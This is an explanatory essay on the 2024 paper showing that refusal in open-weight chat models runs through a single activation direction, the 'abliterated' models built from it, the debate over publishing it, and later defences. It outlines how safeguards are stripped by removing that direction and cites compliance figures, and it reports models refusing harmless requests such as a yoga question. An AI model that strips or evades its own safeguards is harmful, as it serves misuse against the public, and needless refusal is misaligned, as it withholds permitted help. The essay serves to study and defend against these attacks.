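# The decision to publish "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction", and the abliterated models that followed

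## What the paper found and what it made public

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" is a 2024 paper about how chatbots refuse some requests. Its authors studied language models whose internal workings anyone can inspect. In every model they tested, one pattern of internal activity largely controlled whether the model refused, and when they suppressed that pattern, the model seldom refused. They published the finding with a working demonstration, and other people soon used it to make and share models without safeguards. Judging the decision to publish requires asking how much the result added to what people could already do and to what researchers understood.

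### Open weights, refusals and directions

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model handles text well. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 report, likens them to the knobs and dials of a machine. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article in a counterterrorism journal, points out that the developer of such a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it. Other companies publish the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter these open-weight models, and nobody can recall the published files.

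A base model has learned only to continue text and has no consistent tendency to refuse requests. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it follows instructions and refuses requests they consider harmful. NPR notes that this training is imperfect. Models still comply with some harmful requests, and users complain about refusals of harmless ones.

As a model processes text, it computes activations, which are thousands of numbers for each fragment of a word that change from one stage of the computation to the next. Researchers often treat a concept as a direction in the space of those numbers. Weather readings are a fair analogy. A station that records temperature, humidity, pressure and wind speed also captures mugginess, as a particular combination of heat and humidity, without having an instrument for it. If each day is a point in a space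 with one axis per instrument, mugginess is a direction in that space, and muggier days lie further along it. Someone could remove the mugginess from a day's readings without changing the pressure or wind speed.

Unlike edits to a weather record, which leave the weather unchanged, edits to a language model's activations can change its answer, because the model's later stages compute their results from the activations of the earlier ones. Researchers can therefore edit the activations to test whether a direction drives a behaviour or merely accompanies it.

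### From a circuit to a direction

Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso began the project in a mentoring programme for AI safety research. Their mentor was Nina Panickssery, a researcher in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Arditi continued the project in a second programme under Neel Nanda. They originally wanted to find the "refusal circuit", the components inside a model that work together to produce a refusal, rather than a way to remove refusals. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the forum post that first announced the result, Arditi (2024) recounts that the team found the rough outlines of such a circuit but learned little from it.

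So they moved from studying the model's components to studying the concepts that its activations represent. The single direction was a fallback, an idea Arditi had while working with the project's partial results. A footnote to the post suggests that the first plan may have stalled because there was no dedicated refusal circuit to find. Refusal is a product of fine-tuning, which seems to adjust mechanisms a model already has more than it builds new ones.

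The new hypothesis was that refusals pass through a bottleneck. Requests for a phishing email and a defamatory article have little in common as text, but both might raise the same internal signal, which might then put the model into something like a refusing mode. If so, removing the signal should stop refusals of every kind, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

Both predictions held. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested 13 open-weight chat models, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The models' developers had used two broad kinds of training to teach them to refuse, so the result is hard to attribute to one company's training method.

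### What the tests measured

To test the first prediction, the authors used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering areas such as disinformation, fraud, malware and physical harm. The unaltered models refused nearly all of them. When the authors suppressed the direction, the models refused far fewer requests and gave unsafe answers instead.

The researchers scored each answer in two ways. One score recorded whether it contained a stock phrase of refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". For the other, a separate model judged whether the content was harmful. The two scores can disagree. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, an altered Llama 3 model agreed to help but then explained that the Earth is round, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. An altered Qwen model opened its answer to another request with a refusal, then supplied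 the harmful material anyway.

To test the second prediction, the authors added the direction while the models answered ordinary requests, 128 of them in the forum post and 100 in the paper, and the models began refusing these too. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, a Gemma model replied that it could not provide the information because yoga might be dangerous. This half of the result surprised the authors less, since earlier work had pointed towards it. If only suppression had worked, the direction might have been just one of many parts that a refusal needs. Because adding it is also enough to cause a refusal, the case that it acts as a switch is much stronger.

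The paper's most precise before-and-after figures come from a separate test on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The table gives the percentage of requests each model complied with. Chat models usually run with a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that precedes the conversation, and the system prompt made a large difference in one model family.

| Model | Unaltered | Direction suppressed, default system prompt | Direction suppressed, no system prompt |
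|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The Qwen results fit the paper's title, but the Llama 2 results are less clear. Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, and with that prompt in place the largest altered Llama 2 model still refused almost every request. The prompt's wording alone does not seem to explain this, because the same text reduced compliance only slightly in two of the altered Qwen models, from 79.2% to 75.5% in one and from 84.3% to 78.0% in the other. The authors suspect that Llama 2 models respond more strongly to such instructions in general, but they did not settle the question. Suppressing the direction seems to have removed the trained habit of refusing but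 not, in Llama 2, the ability to refuse when instructed to. This offers little protection, because whoever runs an open-weight model also chooses its system prompt.

The authors also tested whether removing refusal damaged the models' other abilities. On three standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, the scores of the largest model in each of the five families changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points, some up and some down. On a fourth test, TruthfulQA, all five models' scores fell, by between 1.0 and 3.5 points. The authors think this may be because TruthfulQA asks about conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse. The result was later so useful to people with no interest in interpretability in large part because the models' other abilities survived almost intact.

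Researchers already knew that adding certain strings of apparent gibberish to the end of a harmful request can make a model comply, but they had no good explanation. The paper links this effect to the refusal direction. In one small Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues found that one such string strongly suppressed the direction, while a random string of the same length left its activation high. The components that normally responded to the harmful part of the request responded to the gibberish instead. They studied only one such string in one model and present the finding as preliminary.

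### What the authors did not claim

The "refusal direction" is named for what it does, and the authors do not claim to know what it represents. It might stand for "harm" or "danger", with refusal as the consequence, or for something that has no name in English. They also do not know how a model gets from the words of a request to the direction, or from the direction to the words of a refusal. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* states that this is far from a complete understanding. The authors describe the paper as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how best to find such directions, and they regard every measure of model coherence they used as flawed in some way.

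They were also unsure how widely the finding applied. They had not tested proprietary models or any model with more than 72 billion parameters, and warned that future models, perhaps trained by other methods, might not share the pattern.

There is now some evidence on that last point, and it mostly supports the finding. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) repeated the suppression test on four newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer, using 487 prompts. Refusals fell in all four. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the refusal rate fell from 93.4% to 7.0% or 3.5%, depending on which of two versions of the direction the researchers suppressed. In Qwen3-8B it fell from 60.0% to 8.5% or 7.5%. These models are still fairly small, so the results leave the question about scale open.

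Later research has challenged the title's claim that a single direction mediates refusal. Researchers have found families of directions that can each control refusal, according to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in multilingual models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal, such as declining a dangerous request and declining a task the model cannot do, have distinct directions. These findings mean that the title oversimplifies what happens inside the models, though they don't make the original intervention less effective.

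### The order of release

Arditi published the forum post on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, on 27 April 2024. He presented it as a preview of a coming paper, but it already explained the method, reported results across the model families, and noted that a simple change to a model's weights would make the effect permanent. It also linked to a demonstration notebook of ready-to-run code. A short ethics section gave the authors' reasons for thinking that none of this created new risk. The next day, after an argument in the comments over credit, the authors added an account of earlier related work.

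The full paper followed in June 2024 on arXiv, a public repository for research papers, and a note dated 18 June on the forum post pointed readers to it. It added the comparison with other ways of defeating refusals, the tests of general ability and the analysis of gibberish strings. Arditi and colleagues released their code with the paper and published it in the main track of NeurIPS 2024, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

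By the time the paper appeared, the method and a working demonstration of it had been public for seven weeks. Peer reviewers could improve the science, but they had no say in whether the technique became public. The research team had in effect made that decision themselves when they put up the forum post.

A developer outside the team, who posts under the name FailSpy, coined "abliteration" in May 2024 for altered models shared on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to CTC Sentinel, the word combines "obliteration" and "ablation", the researchers' term for removing part of a system to see what it was doing. It now covers variations on the original technique, all of which alter an open-weight model so that it no longer expresses the refusal direction and so rarely refuses.

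### Why open weights make the difference

The paper's methods require access to a model's weights and activations, which people who use a chatbot through a company's website do not have. They can still try to get around refusals with a cleverly worded prompt, but the company can watch for that and adjust the model in response. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge the need for access to the weights as an obvious limitation of their method. The models behind commercial services may well have refusal directions too, but the paper does not test this, and customers could not access those directions if they existed.

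Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the access needed to make this alteration. One person can alter the model and post the result, and everyone who downloads that copy gets a model that rarely refuses, without needing to understand how it was altered. The original developer can later release a better-defended version, but the old file and its altered copies stay in circulation. NPR points out that because people run these models on their own machines, the developer can't see what they ask.

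## The authors' argument for publishing, and whether its premises held

Arditi and colleagues knew they were publishing a new way to remove safeguards from models that can't be withdrawn once released. In a short "Ethical considerations" section of their forum post, they ask whether publishing it was "net good". Their answer depends on marginal risk, the harm a publication adds beyond what people could already do without it.

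### From "no new risk" to a little

In numbered form, the argument in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* is this:

1. Fine-tuning on a set of harmful examples can already undo a chat model's safety training, cheaply, and this is well known.
2. The new method is simpler and cheaper still, but it is not the first to remove the safeguards from open-weight chat models.
3. Every chat model in the study has a public base model, which nobody trained to refuse.
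4. Disclosing the method therefore introduces no new risk.

The premises don't establish that publishing added no new risk. The authors call their method "even simpler and cheaper" than fine-tuning, so it may attract people who would never have bothered with fine-tuning. Their conclusion holds only if the cost and trouble of fine-tuning had not been stopping anyone, a premise missing from the post.

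The authors also hoped that publishing another demonstration of how brittle safety training is would inform decisions about releasing more powerful models and push researchers towards more robust methods. This hope is somewhat at odds with the rest of their argument, because people would learn less from another demonstration if it was already widely known that safeguards could be removed cheaply.

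The ethics statement in the paper's final version, from October 2024, is more guarded. Arditi and colleagues put the cost of altering a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5 of computing. They concede that the method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing safeguards, but don't think it substantially changes the risk of releasing open weights. They omit their earlier point about base models without explaining why.

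The paper's claim is weaker than the post's and easier to defend, but it makes publishing harder to justify. Any benefit is enough if publishing carries no risk, but once there is some risk, the benefits have to outweigh it. The authors don't attempt that comparison in the paper or the post.

### Was fine-tuning a real substitute?

Fine-tuning could remove safeguards by April 2024. The post cites two studies from 2023. In one, Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2 70B, a model that Arditi's team also tested.

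Fine-tuning away a model's refusals is harder and more expensive for some people than for others. It requires collecting suitable examples, finding hardware that can train the model, and knowing enough about training not to ruin the model. This wouldn't trouble a well-funded group, but it could easily put off a hobbyist with one graphics card. The new method requires no further training.

The authors treated this difference as significant when discussing the value of their research. In the discussion under the post, one reader doubted that anyone trying to remove refusals would choose this method over careful fine-tuning. Replies pointed out that fine-tuning is expensive and inconvenient, and one of the authors described the new method's ease and low cost as one of its main selling points. That ease presumably appealed to people other than researchers too.

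Fine-tuning may also become a worse substitute for abliteration with time. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that protections built to withstand fine-tuning can still fail against abliteration. The first premise is that describing abliteration adds little while people can remove refusals by fine-tuning. If a developer blocked fine-tuning but not abliteration, publishing the method would no longer be redundant. The premise could therefore have been true in 2024 and still weaken as defences against fine-tuning improve. It hasn't weakened much yet, because existing defences also tend to fail when an attacker makes small changes to the fine-tuning.

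### Earlier methods and public base models

The premise that the method was not the first of its kind also held, and the argument over credit in the comments supports it better than the ethics section does. Andy Zou, the lead author of earlier work on steering models through their activations, pointed to a public notebook that had already used a related technique to bypass a refusal by a Llama 2 model. Panickssery had also posted an early variant, though she said it damaged the model's text too much to be useful.

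The authors replied that Zou's notebook covered one prompt on one model, and said they had added an intervention that consistently got past refusals and left the model coherent. This is a good answer to the question of credit, but it weakens the claim that publishing added no new risk. Someone who wants a usable unrestricted model would look for consistency and coherence, and an unreliable earlier method was not much of a substitute.

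The near misses do support the authors in another way. Several people were working close to the same result within about a year of each other, so someone else would probably have found a reliable version before long. If so, the post only made the technique available some months earlier.

The premise about base models is the weakest. It is accurate for the models in the study, but a base model makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. An abliterated chat model still follows instructions, so it is much more convenient to use. Anyone with the skill to turn a base model into a helpful assistant without refusals could also have fine-tuned the refusals out of the chat model, so the public base models added little to what the fine-tuning premise already covered. The premise also fails when a developer releases only the chat version of a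 model.

### One uploader and many downloaders

The premises support the claim that an unrestricted copy of any popular open-weight model would have appeared with or without the paper. But "no new risk" also covers how many models people would alter, how soon after release they would do it, and how many people would be able to, and the premises don't settle those questions.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two can differ. Suppose 20 people have the skill and equipment to fine-tune away a model's refusals. Each has a 10% chance of doing so and sharing the result for a popular model, and a 1% chance for an obscure one. A simpler method then raises the number of people able to do it to 500. The example conservatively assumes that each person's chance stays the same. If *n* people act independently, each with probability *p*, the chance that at least one uploads a copy is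 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Illustrative case | People able to do it | Expected copies | Chance of at least one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular model, fine-tuning only | 20 | 2 | 88% |
| Popular model, simpler method | 500 | 50 | almost 100% |
| Obscure model, fine-tuning only | 20 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Obscure model, simpler method | 500 | 5 | 99% |

The authors are nearly right about the popular model. If 10,000 people want an unrestricted version, one skilled uploader can supply them all, and the next 49 uploads add little except choice. The simpler method makes a large difference for obscure models, raising the share with an unrestricted copy from about 18% to about 99%.

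The first abliterated copy of a popular model also appears sooner. If people upload copies at random times in the first hundred days after the model's release, the first of two copies appears around day 33 on average, and the first of fifty around day 2.

How much this matters depends on the harm. Someone who wants help with something seriously dangerous will look for the most capable unrestricted model, which is likely to be a popular one that somebody would have altered anyway. Extra copies of weaker models don't help that person, but getting a new, stronger model a month earlier might. Casual misuse depends on how easily people come across an unrestricted model that runs on their computer, so the number and variety of altered models plausibly make a difference.

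Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, draws a related distinction in an interview for *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He says that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering such models to everyone goes further. The distinction is a good one, but it applies more to the sites that host the files than to the paper, because a site can distribute a fine-tuned model just as widely as an abliterated one.

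### What Nanda and Arditi thought later

Nanda discussed the decision to publish again in a long comment under the post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. The comment probably dates from the winter of 2025–26, when LessWrong, a sister forum that also carries the post, held its annual review of posts from 2024.

Nanda recalls that the team discussed "somewhat" whether publishing was a good idea, and that he considered it "clearly fine". It was common knowledge that people could cheaply fine-tune the refusals out of a model, so anyone who cared would do that. With open models, one person who did so could share the result with everyone else. The post omits the premise that cost was not holding anyone back, or at least not anyone who mattered.

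"I was wrong on that one", he writes, because "there was real demand". He guesses that people wanted the method mainly because it is easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, which matters most to open-source enthusiasts with little computing power. Good libraries and tutorials written by other people also helped.

He still doesn't think publication did much damage. He believes unrestricted open models would have been available either way, and that the paper "hasn't really made a big difference on that front". He had hoped it would make people more aware of how fragile the safeguards on open models are. He thinks it probably did, but he doesn't know whether anything changed as a result. He guesses that none of these effects is very significant and that the paper's influence on research outweighs them.

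Nanda concedes that he underestimated how many people would use the method, but maintains that unrestricted models would have existed without it. Because he is judging his own project, the admission is more persuasive than the defence. It is also better supported, since people went on to share thousands of abliterated models. He offers no data to show that such models would have been available anyway, although the earlier fine-tuning work makes it likely, at least for popular models. If he is right on both counts, the post's "no new risk" was wrong and the paper's "marginally lowers the bar" was closer to the truth. Even "marginally" looks like an underestimate for people with little money or training, who gained the most from a cheaper method.

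Little of Arditi's later view is on record. "I honestly feel a bit torn", he told Stokel-Walker in November 2026. Stokel-Walker's article had just described the confusion over whether Hugging Face should host abliterated models at all, so the remark is weak evidence that he regrets the paper. In *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Chinese-language news report that summarises the article, 何 (2026) writes that Arditi wants a middle way between models that developers control completely and models with almost every restriction removed. Researchers would look for ways to let people customise a model without removing all its safeguards. Abliteration in its original form doesn't offer that, because it suppresses refusals of every kind at once.

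### The same argument in 2026

Later authors have used the same reasoning to release finished models as well as methods. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (November 2026), which compares ways of removing refusals, produced 46 altered models and released 36 openly and five with gated access, withholding the other five. Its ethics statement relies on the argument that "comparable models are already available".

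For nine of the ten original models in the study, other people had already published versions with the refusals removed. The author does not claim that these versions work equally well, and for four of the nine did not measure how often they still refuse. The author could find no public abliterated version of the tenth, OLMo-2-32B, so the argument from availability fails for that model. The five models based on it are behind a gate, but the gate approves every request automatically. It requires a Hugging Face account and passes the requester's contact details to the author, who acknowledges that it "does not limit who can obtain the weights".

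The five withheld models are versions of Google's Gemma-2-27B. Abliterated copies of that model were already public, so releasing them would have been consistent with the argument. The author withheld them because Google's terms may forbid redistributing them, which is unrelated to risk. The models that added most to what was available were released behind a gate that stops nobody.

The study has reasons for releasing weights as well as results. Models rebuilt from the stored settings are not identical to the originals, so other researchers need the original files to check the findings. The files also give developers of defences and detectors a fixed set of altered models to test against. The author kept the models' answers to harmful prompts private. These are sensible considerations, but they would apply just as well if access were limited to researchers who had shown why they needed it.

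The argument from availability is flawed because each release adds to what the next author can cite as already available. Before November 2026, someone thinking of publishing an abliterated OLMo-2-32B could not have pointed to an existing one, and now anyone can. The same applies to methods. Suppose five authors in turn each publish an improvement that halves the effort of removing refusals. Each can honestly describe the contribution as marginal, since the previous method was already half as good, but together they have cut the effort by 97%.

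Comparing every publication with the situation before the first one would avoid this problem, but it would also blame the latest author for everything that came earlier. It is fairer to ask what would happen if everyone in the same position published. That test is stricter than considering one paper alone, though restraint among researchers has a limited effect when hobbyists who aren't bound by academic conventions write much of the software. Restraint would matter most for early steps like the April 2024 post, because they require research skill and few people can take them.

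### Options short of silence

The team could have published the finding but delayed it, withheld the code, or notified the models' developers in advance. Neither the post nor the paper's ethics statement mentions any of these options. The only sign of deliberation is Nanda's recollection that they discussed the question "somewhat", and he doesn't name the options they considered. They may have discussed some of these privately. They did release code, publishing the demonstration notebook with the post.

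Notifying developers first would have been the easiest option. Software security researchers often tell a company about a flaw before the public so that the company has time to fix it. In this case there was no known fix, and none could have reached copies that people had already downloaded. Meta, Google and the others might still have tested their next models against the method before releasing them. That benefit is small, but giving notice would have taken only a few emails.

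Withholding the code might have slowed the method's spread a little, but the written description was enough for a competent programmer to implement it. Nanda partly credits the method's popularity to libraries and tutorials that others wrote, so convenience evidently mattered. Some readers also commented under the post that they could not reproduce the result on Llama 3 models, even with the notebook. Withholding the code would also have made the result harder for other researchers to check, when the authors were already defending its originality.

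The authors could have waited seven weeks and released the finding with the full paper, or waited longer for peer review. But unless developers used that time to prepare a defence, a delay would mostly have postponed the same outcome, and perhaps not for long, because others were working so close to the result. A delay would have made more sense if the authors had also notified developers.

The authors could also have left the permanent version of the alteration out of their first post, which would have weakened the central finding very little. Temporarily suppressing the direction while a model runs is enough to support the scientific claim, whereas sharing an altered file requires the permanent change. Skilled readers would probably have worked out the permanent version themselves, so leaving it out might have delayed them by only a few weeks.

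## What interpretability and defence research gained

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" conceded that its method made safeguards slightly easier to remove, so the case for publishing it depended on its value to research. Readers were already debating that value under the forum post in the spring of 2024.

### Safety property or company policy?

One commenter liked the work but regretted that people who worry about human extinction took the "safety" framing of refusals seriously. In the commenter's view, a model that does what its user asks isn't misaligned, or is at most misaligned with "corporate censorship policies".

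Nanda replied that the project was interpretability research first. The team chose refusal as a real behaviour on which to test whether understanding a model's internals was useful, and didn't claim it was an especially important safety problem. He does think refusals matter for preventing misuse. Later models may be able to help terrorists make biological weapons, and he wants the models companies offer as a service to be as hard to trick as possible. Other readers pointed out that it isn't always clear whose wishes count. For example, a model browsing the web may find a page with instructions to send someone its user's private data, and it should decline.

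Nanda's answer is convincing for models that companies run themselves. It is weaker for open-weight models, where the person giving the instructions can usually remove the refusals too. Another reader thought that developers should not train models that could materially help with biological weapons, or should destroy them, rather than release them and hope that nobody defeats the safeguards. Anyone who accepts the original objection should also think that abliteration does little harm, so the objection is more a reason to doubt the paper's importance than to oppose its publication.

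### Did it beat fine-tuning?

A more sceptical commenter saw no useful improvement on existing ways of removing refusals, and so did not think the result was evidence against the team's techniques being "fake". This reflects a standing worry in interpretability that researchers can find a pattern that looks meaningful, build an explanation around it and be wrong about what the model is doing.

Rohin Shah, another commenter, thought this went too far. He said that researchers who look for anything interpretable will find something, but that this team had picked a behaviour from the small set that people care about and had succeeded in changing it. The sceptic agreed that this made the result slightly better. A third commenter suggested the stricter test of doing something hard on a real system that existing methods can't do. The paper didn't pass that test in 2024, because fine-tuning could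 already remove refusals. Nanda largely accepted this. He called a cheaper way to strip safeguards "a real result (albeit the opposite of useful)" and wanted more careful comparisons before saying even that with confidence.

Nanda's one telling example was Simon Lermen, who had helped show that fine-tuning could undo Llama 2's safety training. When Lermen needed an unrestricted Llama 3 70B for safety testing, he used the new method instead, though with Arditi's help. Nanda later said the method was popular enough for him to claim it beat the alternatives "on some metric".

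That reading is fair but awkward for a defence of publication, because the evidence that the research had a practical use is also evidence that people used it to remove safeguards. The scientific result would be just as informative if nobody had shared an altered model.

### The dispute over credit

Within about a day of the post, Dan Hendrycks passed on a complaint from Andy Zou, who wrote that a section of *Representation Engineering* (2023) "shows exactly this". The two had worked together on that paper, which is about reading and altering the concepts in a model's activations.

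Arditi replied that the section showed something else. Zou and colleagues had found a pattern that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with 90% accuracy, even when they added a jailbreak, text designed to get past refusals, and the model complied. The pattern therefore tracked whether a request was harmful, not whether the model would refuse it. They had then amplified the pattern to make one model, Vicuna 13B, refuse more often, but the section did not report getting past refusals. Zou answered that getting past them, as in the public notebook, took only a trivial change. Zou also said that knowingly leaving out such closely related work is generally considered plagiarism or citation misconduct, though the norms for a blog post are looser.

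The team agreed to cite the 2023 paper but maintained that their own work was original. Arditi apologised for not having cited it. On 28 April the team added a related-work section to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, acknowledging that their results on causing refusals overlap significantly with the 2023 paper, and removed a section telling readers how to cite the post. Hendrycks considered the matter resolved once Nanda had agreed to cite the earlier work, provided the coverage was fair.

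Panickssery defended the post's originality. She said she had learned from her own attempts that refusals are easy to reduce but hard to eliminate without getting the details right, and that she found no sign the 2023 paper had worked out those details for removing refusals. She was not neutral, since she had mentored the project's first phase and later co-authored the resulting paper.

The less the post added to earlier work, the less researchers learned from it and the less it helped anyone who wanted an unrestricted model. It is therefore hard for the authors to claim an important advance with no added risk, or for a critic to call the post both a duplicate and a dangerous disclosure.

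The benefit and the risk don't have to shrink by the same amount, though. People who wanted unrestricted models gained a reliable new method, while many researchers seem to have gained from the older idea behind it. Nanda recalls that he already considered it standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to single directions, so he didn't expect the paper to be a big deal. But many readers had never met the idea, and the paper demonstrated it vividly. He often meets people who wrongly believe that the paper invented steering models with directions, and admits that the team "accidentally claimed some credit" for the broader finding.

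### How influential the paper became

In the same comment, from the winter of 2025–26, Nanda says the paper had more than 400 citations, the most of any he has supervised in the mentoring programme. He also says that for a while people often named it when he asked what drew them into the field, and that it inspired at least some research at every frontier AI company. In March 2026, Paper Digest, a service that tracks research, ranked the paper 15th among the most influential NeurIPS 2024 papers.

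This is why he thinks the paper's effect on research outweighs its other effects. The paper did influence research, but citation counts don't distinguish papers with better attacks from papers with better defences, and some of the follow-up work contains both. The later papers' findings would make a stronger case for a benefit.

### What later research made of the single direction

Some later research strengthens the original claim. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, used harmful and harmless prompts translated into 14 languages and found that a refusal direction identified in English carries over to the others. Arditi's team had worked mainly in English, so their result could easily have failed to generalize to other languages.

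Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used a more precise search and found many refusal directions where the earlier paper had described one. Some form cones of up to five dimensions, in which any mixture of a few basic directions also controls refusal. Others operate independently of one another. Two directions at right angles can still interfere with each other in the model's later layers, so the researchers counted directions as independent only if altering one left the other's effect unchanged.

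Removing the new directions also did less collateral damage. An unaltered Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA, the test on which all the altered models in the 2024 paper scored lower than the originals. It scored 52.8 with the original kind of direction removed and 56.7 with the new kind. Across seven models, the new directions avoided about 40% of the loss on average. At least part of the damage therefore came from an imprecise direction, not from the loss of refusals itself.

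*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* offers an explanation for why one direction seemed to be enough when there are so many. It compared 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests with missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed considerably, but strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for clarification.

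Removing a direction was more selective. Without the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or impossible for them to fulfil. An abliterated model may therefore still decline requests for reasons other than safety.

Later research has also made progress on whether the direction represents refusal or harm, which *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* left open. *Minionese* summarises a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for refusal and harm. A jailbroken model can comply with a request while its activations still mark the request as harmful. This agrees with the result from *Representation Engineering* that Arditi had cited in his defence.

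*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the activations behind refusals of harmless requests spread over more dimensions than those behind refusals of harmful ones. Removing one direction may therefore miss much of what makes a model refuse harmless requests.

Most of these studies start from the 2024 result, even the ones that complicate it, and that is good evidence of its scientific value.

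### Side effects

The 2024 paper tested whether altered models kept their abilities and found that they mostly did. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested the inclinations of one Gemma 4 model, one Qwen3 model and an abliterated copy of each. Each model played the research director of a fund and bet on whether a share would rise or fall, using a fixed file of analysts' notes and a debate. The study covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, with five answers for each case, giving 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in all.

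The task gave the models no reason to refuse, and none of them did. Short-term share prices are close to unpredictable, so a consistent difference between a model and its altered copy is better evidence of disposition than of skill. None of the four models was good at picking shares. The abliterated Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen.

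The result about optimism is the most credible because Fafuła registered that prediction in advance. A second prediction, about answers with very low confidence, failed because almost no answers had confidence that low. Fafuła also found that the altered models use fewer words of doubt, but this finding relies on a word list finalized only after the run.

This evidence is limited to two model families and one task. Both altered copies also came from the same uploader, and Nanda believes that people who abliterate models often add some training afterwards, so it isn't certain that removing the refusal direction caused the shift. The cause matters less to users, since either way the copy they download may make different decisions on subjects unrelated to refusal.

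### Two defences against abliteration

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" also expressed the hope that the work would motivate more robust safeguards. Researchers have since built several defences aimed specifically at abliteration. Two from late 2026 try to disrupt its necessary first step, which is to locate the model's refusal direction by comparing how the model processes harmful and harmless requests.

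*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) alters a few little-used parts of the model so that harmful requests produce a strong extra signal unrelated to refusal. An attacker who looks for the refusal direction finds mostly this decoy, removes it and leaves the actual refusal mechanism in place. One run takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor, while defences that retrain the model take between one and 15 hours.

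The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B complied with under three kinds of attack. RepBend is an earlier defence that retrains the model. The decoy figure in the last row comes from a version with more varied decoys.

| Attack | No defence | Decoys | RepBend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard abliteration | 85.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Automated tool that tries many alterations | 88.7 | 18.0 | 1.3 |
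| Attacker who adapts to the defence | not reported | 65 | 58 |

The decoys kept compliance with harmful requests below 10% under the standard attack in all six model families in the main comparison. Neither method stops an attacker who notices the defence and keeps trying. The decoys also made the model slightly more reluctant to answer harmless requests. Muhamed and colleagues repaired this by removing a single direction linked to unnecessary refusals, which raised compliance with harmless requests from 91.6% to 99.2%. One direction evidently has a large effect on unnecessary refusals too, even if the full pattern is broader.

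Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to stop attackers from finding a direction to remove. They train the model to represent harmful and harmless requests alike along the direction abliteration targets, while still refusing the harmful ones and answering the rest. Its refusals then have to depend on something that removing the direction doesn't affect.

They compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models, under four forms of abliteration and one simple prompting trick. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and combines resistance to attack with coherent, direct answers, few unnecessary refusals and retained knowledge. INSEP averaged 0.799, compared with 0.563 for the next-best defence and 0.469 for undefended models. Combining the measures was a good decision, because a broken model can look safe. One of the other defences nearly eliminated harmful answers from a small Llama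 model, but the model also refused 86% of harmless requests. Each of the other six scored worse than no defence on at least one model.

The margin probably overstates INSEP's advantage somewhat, since the rival defences ran at their published default settings. When the researchers tuned the defences on one Qwen model, the best rival rose from 0.459 to 0.763, against 0.864 for INSEP at its defaults. They also didn't test an attacker who searches for a new direction that works on the defended model. Nobody has yet compared INSEP with the decoys, which appeared after its evaluation.

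Neither team tests against fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues showed that defences against fine-tuning can fail against abliteration. An attacker will use whichever method works, so an open-weight model needs protection from both. Muhamed and colleagues also assume that the attacker never obtains the original, undefended model. Their defence therefore applies only to new models that developers publish solely in hardened form.

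A defence that adaptive attackers defeat 65% of the time could still be worth having for an obscure model. If the model attracts only casual attempts with standard tools, the defence might prevent any unrestricted copy from appearing. The same defence gives a popular model almost no protection, because one successful attacker can supply everyone with a copy.

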